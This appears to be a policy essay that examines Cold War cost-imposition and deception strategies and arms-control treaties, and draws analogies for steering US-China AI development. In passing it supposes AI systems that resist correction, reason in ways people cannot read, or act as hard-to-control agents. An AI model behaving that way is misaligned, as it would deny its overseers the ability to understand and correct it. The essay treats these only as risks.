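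Krepinevich and two co-authors argue more specifically that the B-1 forced the Soviets to invest in air defences "at the expense of offensive capabilities", according to Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012). The dates make this hard to accept in full. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, President Reagan revived it in 1981, and the first ones became operational only in 1986, when the Soviet air-defence network had already cost $100 billion or more.

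Soviet planners could respond to a prototype or a budget request. Around 1980 they introduced the S-300 missile and the MiG-31 interceptor, both of which could hit low-flying aircraft. American plans therefore probably influenced what kind of air defence the Soviets bought. It is much less clear that those plans increased total Soviet spending on air defence or took money away from offensive missiles.

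Weinberger seems to have been undecided about whether the air defence network made the Soviet Union less dangerous. In the draft report's section on competitive strategies, he presents the network as an expensive burden that American technology might soon make obsolete. In the section on the Soviet threat, he lists the same missiles and interceptors among the Soviet Union's advantages, and warns that the Soviets wanted to combine a nuclear strike with defences that would limit the damage from American retaliation. Although air defences threaten nobody by themselves, they can make a first strike more tempting. The Soviet Union also still had money for offensive weapons, since the draft describes three new intercontinental missiles under development.

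Weinberger hoped to repeat the strategy with the stealth bomber, which Soviet radar could hardly detect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told Congress that the plane would "exploit the historic Soviet concern with homeland defense". The Soviets would have to spend heavily on new defences for many years, probably at the expense of offensive weapons, and they would have to keep their old defences because the United States would still be flying its older bombers. Schelling's work suggests that if stealth had made air defence hopeless, the Soviets might instead have stopped paying for it and bought more missiles. The Soviet Union collapsed before it became clear which response it would choose.

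### Submarines and the Soviet navy

Weinberger also claimed success in anti-submarine warfare. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones, and the United States could place sensors and patrols along the edges of the oceans that Soviet submarines had to cross. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman, 2015) reports Weinberger's claim that this had drawn "disproportionate expenditures" from the Soviets as they tried to protect their submarines. The Soviets had also designed their surface fleet to defend waters near home rather than threaten the American coast.

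The US Navy had its own reasons for hunting submarines, above all to protect convoys to Europe in a war. The draft of Weinberger's report states that the effort "has proven to be" a successful competitive strategy, which describes a benefit noticed afterwards. The claim about disproportionate spending includes no figure for either side.

The Soviet navy did concentrate on protecting its missile submarines in northern waters, plausibly because it feared American anti-submarine forces. But from the early 1970s, some Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from the seas around the Soviet Union, so those submarines no longer needed to cross the Atlantic. The navy might have stayed closer to home even if American anti-submarine forces had been much less capable.

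A submarine threat does not always lead a rival to spend money on countering it. In a 2014 paper, Ekman puzzled over why China had made no major investment in hunting American submarines, even though they could operate freely in its coastal waters. A planner who had counted on a costly Chinese response would have waited years without getting one.

The retreat of the Soviet fleet made the Atlantic safer for American shipping. Its effect on the risk of nuclear war is harder to judge. Missile submarines were part of the Soviet Union's second-strike force, and a government that is sure it can retaliate can more safely wait during a crisis. In 1986 the head of the US Navy wrote publicly that American forces would attack all Soviet submarines in a war, including those carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders who believed him might have felt pressure to fire those missiles before losing them, or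 to rely more on land-based missiles that they could launch at short notice.

Schelling's missile model implies that a country makes a mistake when it raises the cost of protecting a rival's submarines. The strategy of making Soviet submarines harder to protect was reasonably safe only if the Soviets could and would keep paying for enough ships and aircraft to guard them. If they did, both sides gained something, because the Soviets could not spend the same money on missiles.

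Similar trouble could arise with AI if a state threatened whatever allowed its rival to wait. A government that expected to lose its data centres to sabotage, or its access to chips to new export controls, might deploy a system it did not yet understand while it still could.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight, in March 1983. Many people credit it with pushing the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, is more cautious in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* and believes that it played some role in ending the Cold War. Ekman counts it among the successes of cost imposition and writes that the Soviets appear to have given way when they faced it.

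*A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017) describes how this might have worked. SDI started an argument among Soviet leaders. Those who wanted to match the Americans in space weapons won at first, but they lost credibility when they could not build the weapons, and the leadership realised that it could not compete. Mahnken cites *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who had found the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry.

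Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, draws mainly on the same papers in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) but reaches a very different conclusion. He finds that the Soviets quickly identified ways to avoid a technological race with the United States.

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research and development programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for weapons in space. Podvig traces each project in them and shows that most were already years old. The government had approved a new missile defence system for Moscow in 1978, and work on Skif, a laser for attacking satellites, had begun in 1976. The space programme even included the Mir space station and almost every Soviet satellite then in development. Podvig thinks industry officials added these because a connection with the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) made their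 funding more secure. The Kontakt anti-satellite rocket was a direct response to the United States, but to a weapon outside SDI that the Americans had tested two weeks before.

The history of Skif partly fits Mahnken's account. The 1985 decision moved its first launch forward to 1986, although the engineers would have little more than a mock-up to send. It launched in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Podvig explains the project's end differently. In his account, the political leaders wanted an arms control agreement by 1987 and considered Skif an obstacle to it. Their own experts had also shown them cheap ways to defeat an American defence.

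Most of the other projects never got beyond research on paper, and the ones that did were among the least expensive. Podvig concludes that the Soviet response probably did not measurably strain the economy. Weinberger's draft report partly supports this, describing Soviet missile defence research as larger than SDI and in some areas more than twenty years old. The Reagan administration asked Congress for about $5.2 billion for SDI in fiscal 1988 and $6.3 billion in 1989, so the United States probably spent more on the contest than it caused the Soviet Union to spend.

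Podvig relies on decisions, dates and lists of projects rather than full accounts, so he cannot rule out every hidden cost. But anyone who believes that SDI exhausted the Soviet Union should be able to name the projects the Soviets spent the money on.

SDI also failed to move Soviet money away from ballistic missiles, because the Soviets began developing ways to get the missiles past a defence. It most helped people in the Soviet defence industry, who used it to argue for their own programmes over the objections of more cautious officials. A state trying to steer a rival's AI investment could make the same mistake by giving the rival's most reckless laboratory a better argument for funding.

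### Battleships and anti-aircraft guns

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship it had built in secret. The ship was so fast and heavily armed that every older battleship looked obsolete. Other European navies stopped work on the ships they were building and started over, and Germany had to enlarge the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, to let the new kind of ship through. Some historians therefore credit Britain with imposing heavy costs on Germany, and Britain kept an advantage at sea for at least twenty years.

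Ekman doubts that Britain came out ahead financially. It had the largest fleet of old battleships, so it lost the most when they became obsolete, and the new ships cost up to 30% more than the class before them. He cites a 1991 study that found Britain and Germany put equivalent resources into modernising their navies. He also counts the roughly 150 ships that the British navy retired as a loss. That seems unfair, because Admiral John Fisher, who ran the navy, started scrapping old ships in 1904, before work on Dreadnought began. Many were small vessels whose crews he wanted for better ships, and retiring them saved money.

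Germany was already committed to competing with Britain at sea before Dreadnought, having passed laws for a much larger navy in 1898 and 1900. The new ship led Germany to build more powerful battleships, which Britain did not want. If German spending on the navy took money away from the army, France and Russia benefited most before 1914. Mahnken lists the rivalry between Britain and Germany among those that ended in war.

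The bombing of Germany in the Second World War offers much better evidence that one side's actions diverted the other's resources. Burton Klein, an American economist who studied the German war economy, estimated that air defence took up to a third of German military production. By 1944 Germany was using most of its fighter aircraft against the Western Allies. It also kept thousands of heavy guns around its cities, and many of those guns could have destroyed tanks on the Eastern Front. Without the bombing, Germany would clearly have used these resources in the land war it was losing, where it badly needed them.

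The Allies did not bomb Germany mainly for this purpose. They wanted to destroy its industry and break its people's morale, although some leaders also hoped to help the Soviet army. The campaign was extremely expensive, and about 55,000 British bomber crewmen died in it. Germany responded in the way Schelling later warned about, by building weapons to attack the other side's cities. Its V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp, though the V-2 was a poor use of German money.

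Schelling saw this case as a model for peacetime strategy, but a country under attack every night has little choice about defending itself. A country that faces only a possible attack can decide the danger is exaggerated, wait, or spend its money on threatening the other side.

### What the advocates can fairly claim

The best argument for Krepinevich and Mahnken starts from Mahnken's point that both sides in a competition have limited money, technology and skilled labour. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, and Weinberger told Congress that the Soviets spent about two and a half times as large a share of their output on defence. So even if the Soviet Union spent only as much on air defences as the United States spent on bombers, it gave up more. The United States also needed bombers anyway, so any Soviet spending they provoked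 cost it almost nothing extra.

This argument also makes Soviet habits less of a problem. The bombers may simply have given the air defence generals a good argument against budget cuts. Such influence could be worth billions of dollars without leaving an obvious trace.

Mahnken also judges strategies by more than cost. He asks whether a rival's most dangerous options have become less attractive and which side sets the pace of the competition. The anti-submarine case does well by both measures if one worries more about Soviet warships in the Atlantic than about the safety of Soviet missile submarines. In *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition* (2020), Mahnken makes the modest claim that nobody should dismiss the effect of competitive strategies on Soviet decisions. He also writes that the two superpowers responded to each other far less than "action-reaction" theories predicted.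 If the Soviets ignored many American moves, advocates need evidence that the Soviets responded to these particular ones.

### Hindsight, selection and missing Soviet records

That evidence is scarce, partly because writers have collected the cases knowing how each rivalry ended, which makes it easy to find a strategy in it. Weinberger applied the term "competitive strategies" to bombers and submarine hunters decades after the armed services had started buying them for other reasons. The arguments McNamara made in 1966 and Schlesinger made in 1974 are valuable because neither man knew the result yet, but each was defending a budget request and had reason to mention every possible benefit.

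Ekman observes that defense secretaries also do not advertise failures in their annual reports. One failure he cites is the decision to put several warheads on each missile. McNamara hoped this would overcome the defences he expected the Soviets to build, and the two countries needed more than thirty years to undo the damage. The decision belongs on any list of attempts to exploit an American advantage, but lists that include the bombers seldom include it.

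The choice of countries causes a similar problem. According to National Review, the CSBA study in which Krepinevich and his co-authors made their claim about the B-1 compares Britain before the First World War with the United States in the 1970s. Both countries won the conflicts that followed. A fair test would also include countries that tried the same methods and lost, and rivals that nobody tried to influence.

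The evidence is weakest on the Soviet side. Ekman quotes Mahnken's admission that there had been "no detailed case study" of the contest between bombers and air defences, particularly one using Russian material. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* similarly criticises histories of SDI for relying almost entirely on American sources. Podvig (2013) adds that Soviet memoirs were vague enough for readers to find whatever their politics led them to expect. The internal documents that he and Hoffman later obtained showed little of SDI's supposed effect on Soviet spending. The air defence records might support the advocates' case better, since the Soviets did build that network and spent heavily on it. But someone would have to find documents in which Soviet officials discussed American bombers and then moved money from another weapon to defences against them.

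The table gives the most likely answer to each question on present evidence.

| Case | Did the state intend it? | Did the rival's spending change because of it? | Who paid more? | Did the rival become less dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers and Soviet air defence | Partly, from the 1960s | Probably the type of defence, less clearly the amount | Unclear | Unclear, since missile building continued |
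| Anti-submarine warfare | Mostly noticed afterwards | Probably, though longer-range missiles also mattered | Unknown | Less dangerous at sea, perhaps more so in a nuclear crisis |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Partly | Very little | Probably the United States | No |
| HMS Dreadnought | Doubtful | Yes | About equal | No |
| German air defence | Mostly a by-product | Yes, by a large amount | Unclear | Yes on the battlefield, but it also attacked cities with new weapons |

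## Cases in which deception may have pushed a rival toward danger

A state that cannot change what a rival's options cost might still mislead the rival about them. An American agency could leak forged test results in which a controllable approach to AI beats general agents, or trick Chinese intelligence into believing that American laboratories had given up on agents. No government seems to have tried this with AI, but during the Cold War the United States fed the Soviet Union false information about which technologies worked and which ones Americans were pursuing. American officials mostly wanted to waste Soviet money or mislead Soviet scientists, and in two cases they may have encouraged the Soviets to build more dangerous weapons.

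### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joe Cassidy, an Army sergeant, to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House where a Soviet military intelligence officer also played. After six months the officer invited Cassidy to dinner, and Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for the next 21 years. He gave the Soviets about 45,000 pages of secret documents, all approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because only real secrets would make him believable. David Wise, the journalist who uncovered the case, described it in a television interview, C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000).

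From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed nerve agents. While he was there, the Joint Chiefs had him pass the Soviets the formula for a real, deadly agent that American scientists had found unusable in weapons. Wise said the purpose, "as it's been explained to me at least", was to make the Soviets spend time and money trying to copy it.

Wise conducted 450 interviews with about 200 people, so there is fairly strong evidence that the operation took place. He had much less evidence of its effects. The Army first told him it had no record of the case, then found the file and refused to release it. Cassidy's main Soviet handler would not talk to him. Moscow sent ten people to the United States in connection with the case, which suggests that Soviet intelligence trusted Cassidy, but not that any Soviet chemist used the formula.

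Wise also interviewed Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet scientist who had revealed the existence of Novichok, a nerve agent that Wise called ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. The interview produced no document or witness connecting Novichok with Cassidy's formula. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), Wise's publisher, Penguin Random House, says only that the ploy "could have spurred" the Soviet work, and a *Kirkus Reviews* critic complained that Wise tried to make the story more spectacular than it was.

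Soviet policy at least makes the connection plausible. A senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, said that his country considered chemical weapons secondary but still matched everything the Americans had (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). A ministry with that policy would have wanted to investigate Cassidy's formula, but it would also have developed new nerve agents without him, because the United States had real ones to match.

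The plan was risky because it would waste Soviet money only if Soviet chemists failed where American chemists had. If the Soviets had solved the problem, the United States would have given its enemy a weapon. A state that steers a rival toward a supposed dead end in AI takes the same risk, and AI researchers have often been wrong about which methods would fail.

### The biological weapons programme that had ended

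President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks, converted its laboratories and invited senior Soviet officials to visit. In slides for a talk at the University of Maryland (2013), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, described the officials' response as dismissive.

Meanwhile, another part of the American government was telling Moscow that the announcement was a lie. The FBI and the Army had been passing Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that after November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages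 stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg could not establish whether anyone sent Moscow a correction.

At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons the following April, and secretly violated it from the day it took effect in 1975.

Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the false reports encouraged the Soviet programme. One of the people who passed them on was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff noted that Soviet leaders intensified their work in January 1973. His argument depends heavily on timing. The deception came before both the 1971 and 1973 decisions, but so did advances in Western biology that Soviet scientists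 were anxious to match.

In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of work on one weapon. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. These claims are compatible, because the deception could have enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders would have approved anyway.

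Leitenberg reached his conclusion mainly because the American messages never appear in the Central Committee papers available to him, and none of the Soviet insiders he consulted had heard of them. Neither reason is very strong. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. Zilinskas writes that documents from the time of the decision are still secret, and that the scientists who have talked lacked high enough clearances to know how the leaders decided.

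### Whether the Soviets needed encouragement

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and American deception is not among them. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, so it already had institutes and officials with an interest in continuing. Its armed forces wanted any new military technology that appeared in the West, and under Leonid Brezhnev they had plenty of money to pursue it.

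They also had a persuasive advocate in Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and feared Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. Several scientists who knew the programme said he had no personal interest in weapons but saw them as the way to get funding. He reportedly said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal.

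A large Soviet programme would probably have gone ahead without any American lie, because people like Ovchinnikov were pressing for it. But by Zilinskas's own account, the older programme had faltered by the late 1960s, partly because most senior military officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant. Its supporters needed a new argument, and one they used was that the Soviet Union had to respond to similar work in the United States. They could easily have believed this without a double agent, but his reports would have made it harder for a sceptical official to object.

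The belief also persisted after the operation ended. The University of Maryland slides record that scientists at the defence ministry's institutes heard that the Americans were doing the same work, and that a 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev repeated the claim. By then Soviet intelligence had searched for nearly two decades without finding where in the United States this work was supposedly being done.

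The American decision to stop may itself have encouraged the Soviets. One possible motive Leitenberg lists is the chance to gain an advantage in a field the United States had left. Soviet officials could therefore support the expansion whether they believed Nixon and wanted to get ahead, or believed the double agent and wanted to keep up. The same problem could arise if the United States persuaded China, truthfully or not, that it had abandoned general AI agents. Chinese officials might conclude that such agents were a poor investment, or that China could now lead the world in them.

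### The Farewell case

In 1981 French intelligence obtained some 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet officer code-named Farewell. The documents described how the KGB collected Western technology and listed what it still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of the items on the list, altered so that they would seem genuine but fail later.

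*The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss's article in the CIA's own journal, is the main public account of what followed. Weiss writes that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss had proposed the operation and was proud of it, and he gives no figures for the damage. He also writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design, which is hard to accept without more explanation because it looked very much like the shuttle NASA flew.

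His article does not mention an explosion. That claim comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had also served on the National Security Council. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed wrote that planted software caused a huge explosion in a Siberian gas pipeline. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region where it probably happened, called this rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said that poor construction caused the 1982 explosion. Both men had reputations to protect, and for Reed's version to be true, the CIA must have designed the software, passed it to the KGB and seen it installed within a year of Casey's meeting with Weiss. Unredacted's blog post *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) relied on Weiss and Reed while its author waited for the government to answer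 his requests for documents. Present evidence shows that the sabotage programme was real but does not prove that the CIA caused the explosion.

Even the part Weiss describes would be a bad model for steering AI. The operation made Soviet equipment less reliable, and unreliable chemical plants and gas pipelines can kill people nearby. Slipping flawed chips or code into a rival's AI laboratory might slow its work, but it would also make the laboratory's systems harder for engineers there to predict and correct.

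### The 1984 missile test

The US Army tried four times in 1983 and 1984 to hit a target missile in flight with an interceptor, and reported that the last attempt succeeded. In 1993 the New York Times quoted four unnamed former officials who said that the Pentagon had rigged that test to deceive the Soviets. According to The Independent, the officials alleged that radio beacons had guided the two missiles together. *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they also claimed the wider deception helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars.

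Congress asked its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had prepared to make a near miss look like a hit to Soviet observers in the first two tests. The plan had no effect on those tests, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The auditors found that the interceptor in the fourth test did hit its target, using its own infrared sensor and no beacon. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which the auditors considered reasonable, but the Pentagon had not told Congress.

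So the test was not the fraud the officials described, and their figure for Soviet spending is hard to reconcile with Podvig's finding that the missile defence project barely changed that spending. The case is more useful as a warning that a deception aimed at a rival might also fool the deceiver's own government. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan, and if the Army had staged a hit for Soviet observers, American legislators would have seen the same fake success when deciding how much to spend on missile defence.

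That danger would be greater with AI, because researchers around the world read the same papers. An agency that published forged results favoring a controllable approach would mislead American companies and safety researchers as well as Chinese ones. It could tell the Americans that the results were forged, but then the secret would probably get out.

### How a false signal starts real work

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu describe how states often reveal or conceal new weapons to make rivals revise their military assessments. A false signal can change those assessments by making an option look more likely to work, as Cassidy's formula was meant to do, or by making the rival fear that it lacks something the other side has, as the reports of a secret biological programme might have done.

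An invented example shows how little deception it can take to start a project. A ministry is considering a project that costs 10 and has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100. The project is worth only 5 on average, so the ministry turns it down. Forged results then persuade the ministry that the chance of success is 15%, so the project seems to be worth 15 and work begins. A false report that the enemy already has the technology could have the same effect without changing the odds. If the fear of being left behind makes success worth 300 instead of 100, a 5% chance of it is also worth 15.

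Suppose the ministry discovers the forgery after spending 8 of the 10. The chance of success falls back to 5% and the project is again worth 5, but finishing it costs only another 2, so the ministry carries on. Withdrawing the lie also wouldn't remove the laboratory the ministry built because of it, or the scientists it may have hired by then, who will argue for the next project.

A lie could get Chinese laboratories to start work on a controllable AI system, and they might keep going after they learned the truth, which is what a planner should want. But AI developers can often test a new method on a small model before committing much money to it. If the method fell short of the forged results, they would probably drop it, and might then distrust the whole approach, including versions that could have worked with more effort.

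Getting caught would do wider damage. Weiss thought his operation could not lose, because if the KGB discovered it, the Soviets would doubt everything they had collected. That doubt was useful when the aim was to undermine the Soviets' use of stolen technology. But a government that wants its rival to build safer AI needs the rival to believe some of what it says, such as a warning that a particular training method produces systems that resist correction. Chinese engineers who had caught the Americans forging one result might take such a warning as another trick, or as a sign that the method was worth trying.

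## Cases in which a state made the safer option easier for its rival

A government that wants its rival to choose a safer technology can also help the rival directly. It can explain how the technology works, pay part of the cost, or offer to adopt it at the same time. Schelling thought a subsidy could sometimes work better than a threat, and such help doesn't require deception. The United States tried all three with nuclear weapons.

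### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code, such as a thief or a rebellious officer, from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) shows that the order covered weapons for both American and allied forces.

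A lock against unauthorized use makes a nuclear weapon safer without making it more destructive, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech. The Americans disclosed that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but Soviet engineers had to design their own. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that the United States "shared" the technology, which is too strong if it implies blueprints or hardware. Soviet weapons did later have locks, but Soviet leaders had always kept tight control of their weapons and might have installed them without American advice.

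Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied why the United States helped some nuclear powers secure their weapons but not others. His *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines US dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. The United States had reason to want secure weapons in all four countries, so that alone cannot explain why it treated them differently. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Ding emphasises the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. An official can explain the idea of a combination lock in a speech, but later permissive action links (PALs), which block unauthorised use of a weapon, were built deep inside it. Engineers who helped another country install one might therefore have to learn about its warheads and reveal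 something about their own.

China asked for help with PALs in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that the Chinese would learn too much about American warheads. Weapons scientists from the two countries had begun working together on ways to protect nuclear material, but those contacts ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying.

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, training and other help for Pakistan, but had not provided PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Some Pakistanis suspected that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage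 with China on AI Security* (2025), the Americans feared that if Pakistan had better control of its weapons, it would keep them at a higher state of readiness, and the overall danger would increase. Because the United States never supplied the locks, nobody found out whether that fear was justified.

American help to Russia went much further. The United States paid for safer containers and railway cars for moving warheads, and for better security at storage sites. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, and their scientists began joint projects. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

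RAND concludes that earlier contact between specialists helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, and that a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is plausible because specialists who know each other can judge what is safe to reveal, but four cases with the same supplier can't prove it. Relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually warm in the early 1990s, and Russia badly needed money. Good relations may have produced both the contacts and the cooperation.

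### Agreements that moved the competition

A permissive action link (PAL) adds safety to a weapon the rival already has. A treaty can also influence which weapons the rival buys, by closing some options to both sides. *Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer, 2022) argues that American leaders used arms talks partly to channel nuclear competition toward areas of American advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes this purpose from disarmament and from stability, which means limiting weapons that tempt either side to strike first. Officials with different purposes can support the same treaty.

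The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is his main example. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted tight limits because he thought such defences would upset the nuclear balance. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviets could build. At first they wanted a dozen sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they supported a low limit that would hold the Soviets to the same level.

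In 1970, when it seemed that Congress might pay for more missile defence sites after all, Laird and Packard regretted the limit. The Pentagon then demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, which the Soviets refused. These shifts are good evidence that Laird and Packard wanted an advantage, though they suggest the two were improvising more than following a long-term plan. The final treaty allowed research and some testing, so the United States could keep working on better defences while neither country deployed them widely. Maurer acknowledges that evidence about Soviet motives is limited, and nobody knows how much the Soviets would have spent on missile defence without the treaty.

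The same talks, known as SALT, also produced a five-year agreement on offensive weapons. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based intercontinental missiles and 740 submarine-launched ones, and held the United States to the smaller force it already had. But it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, known as MIRVs. A White House official calculated in June 1972 that the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the more numerous Soviet ones about 3,700. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the agreement "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

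Smith had warned against this in the summer of 1969, saying that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how that happened. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so the American advantage did not last.

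MIRVs on land-based missiles also make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 can destroy only 50 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its victim with 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Each country then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

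Both governments had a chance to ban MIRVs. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them but not on producing them. It was about to finish its own tests, so the ban would mainly have stopped the Soviets from catching up. Kissinger also insisted on inspections inside each country, which he expected the Soviets to reject. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let them keep testing. John McCloy, who chaired a presidential advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that the American position almost guaranteed another round of competition. His committee thought American intelligence could check compliance without inspections.

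The ABM Treaty had also weakened an important argument for MIRVs, that they could overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States deployed them anyway. By then the programme was well advanced, and its supporters had other reasons to want it.

SALT is probably the clearest case of an agreement that shifted the direction of an arms race, but it shifted it toward more dangerous weapons. Nixon and Kissinger had looked for an area of American advantage, as Marshall recommended that same year, and the one they found was bad for both countries.

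Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, gives a more favorable account, arguing that limits on the number of missiles kept the Soviets from answering better American technology with ever larger forces. The 1991 START I treaty also required them to dismantle half their heaviest missiles. But he concedes that for a time the size of Soviet missiles generally offset American improvements. START I came almost twenty years after SALT, when the Soviet Union was about to collapse, so it is hard to say how much American negotiating strategy contributed to the result.

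His example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is stronger. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed similar weapons on ships and aircraft. The Soviets could still compete at sea and in the air, where the United States had better bases and more allies. The treaty also removed missiles that could reach European capitals within minutes, so in this case it increased safety as well as favouring the United States.

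An AI agreement could have the same problem as SALT. Negotiators could count large data centres much more easily than they could inspect training methods, just as they could count missile silos more easily than warheads. If China and the United States agreed to limit compute, their laboratories would work harder to get more from each chip, perhaps through reasoning that people cannot read. An American negotiator looking for an advantage might make this worse. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, which summarises a later study by Maurer, first advises Washington not to limit technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. If the United States led in highly autonomous agents, that rule would exempt them from any agreement, however hard they were to control.

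### The ban on land-based MIRVs

In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II to try to undo the mistake. The treaty would have reduced each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Submarines could still carry missiles with several warheads, because submarines are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

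START II prohibited the dangerous option, and the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) explains that several terms also made the safer one cheaper. Russia could keep 105 of its SS-19 missiles if it reduced each to a single warhead. It could also reuse 90 silos built for the much larger SS-18, after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting a ring too narrow for the old missile. Both countries would finish the reductions by the end of 2000 instead of 2003 if they agreed on a programme of American assistance.

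The United States would still have found the change easier. Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles with MIRVs, so to match the United States under the new limits, it would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). The United States could have met its limit at sea by cutting the warheads on each Trident missile from eight to four.

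The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, but Russia did not ratify it until May 2000. By then Russian politicians hoped to use it to save the ABM Treaty, which they thought American missile defence plans threatened. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* records that Russia made its approval conditional on American acceptance of related agreements from 1997. Congress never voted on the whole package. In June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty that replaced START II did not restrict MIRVs.

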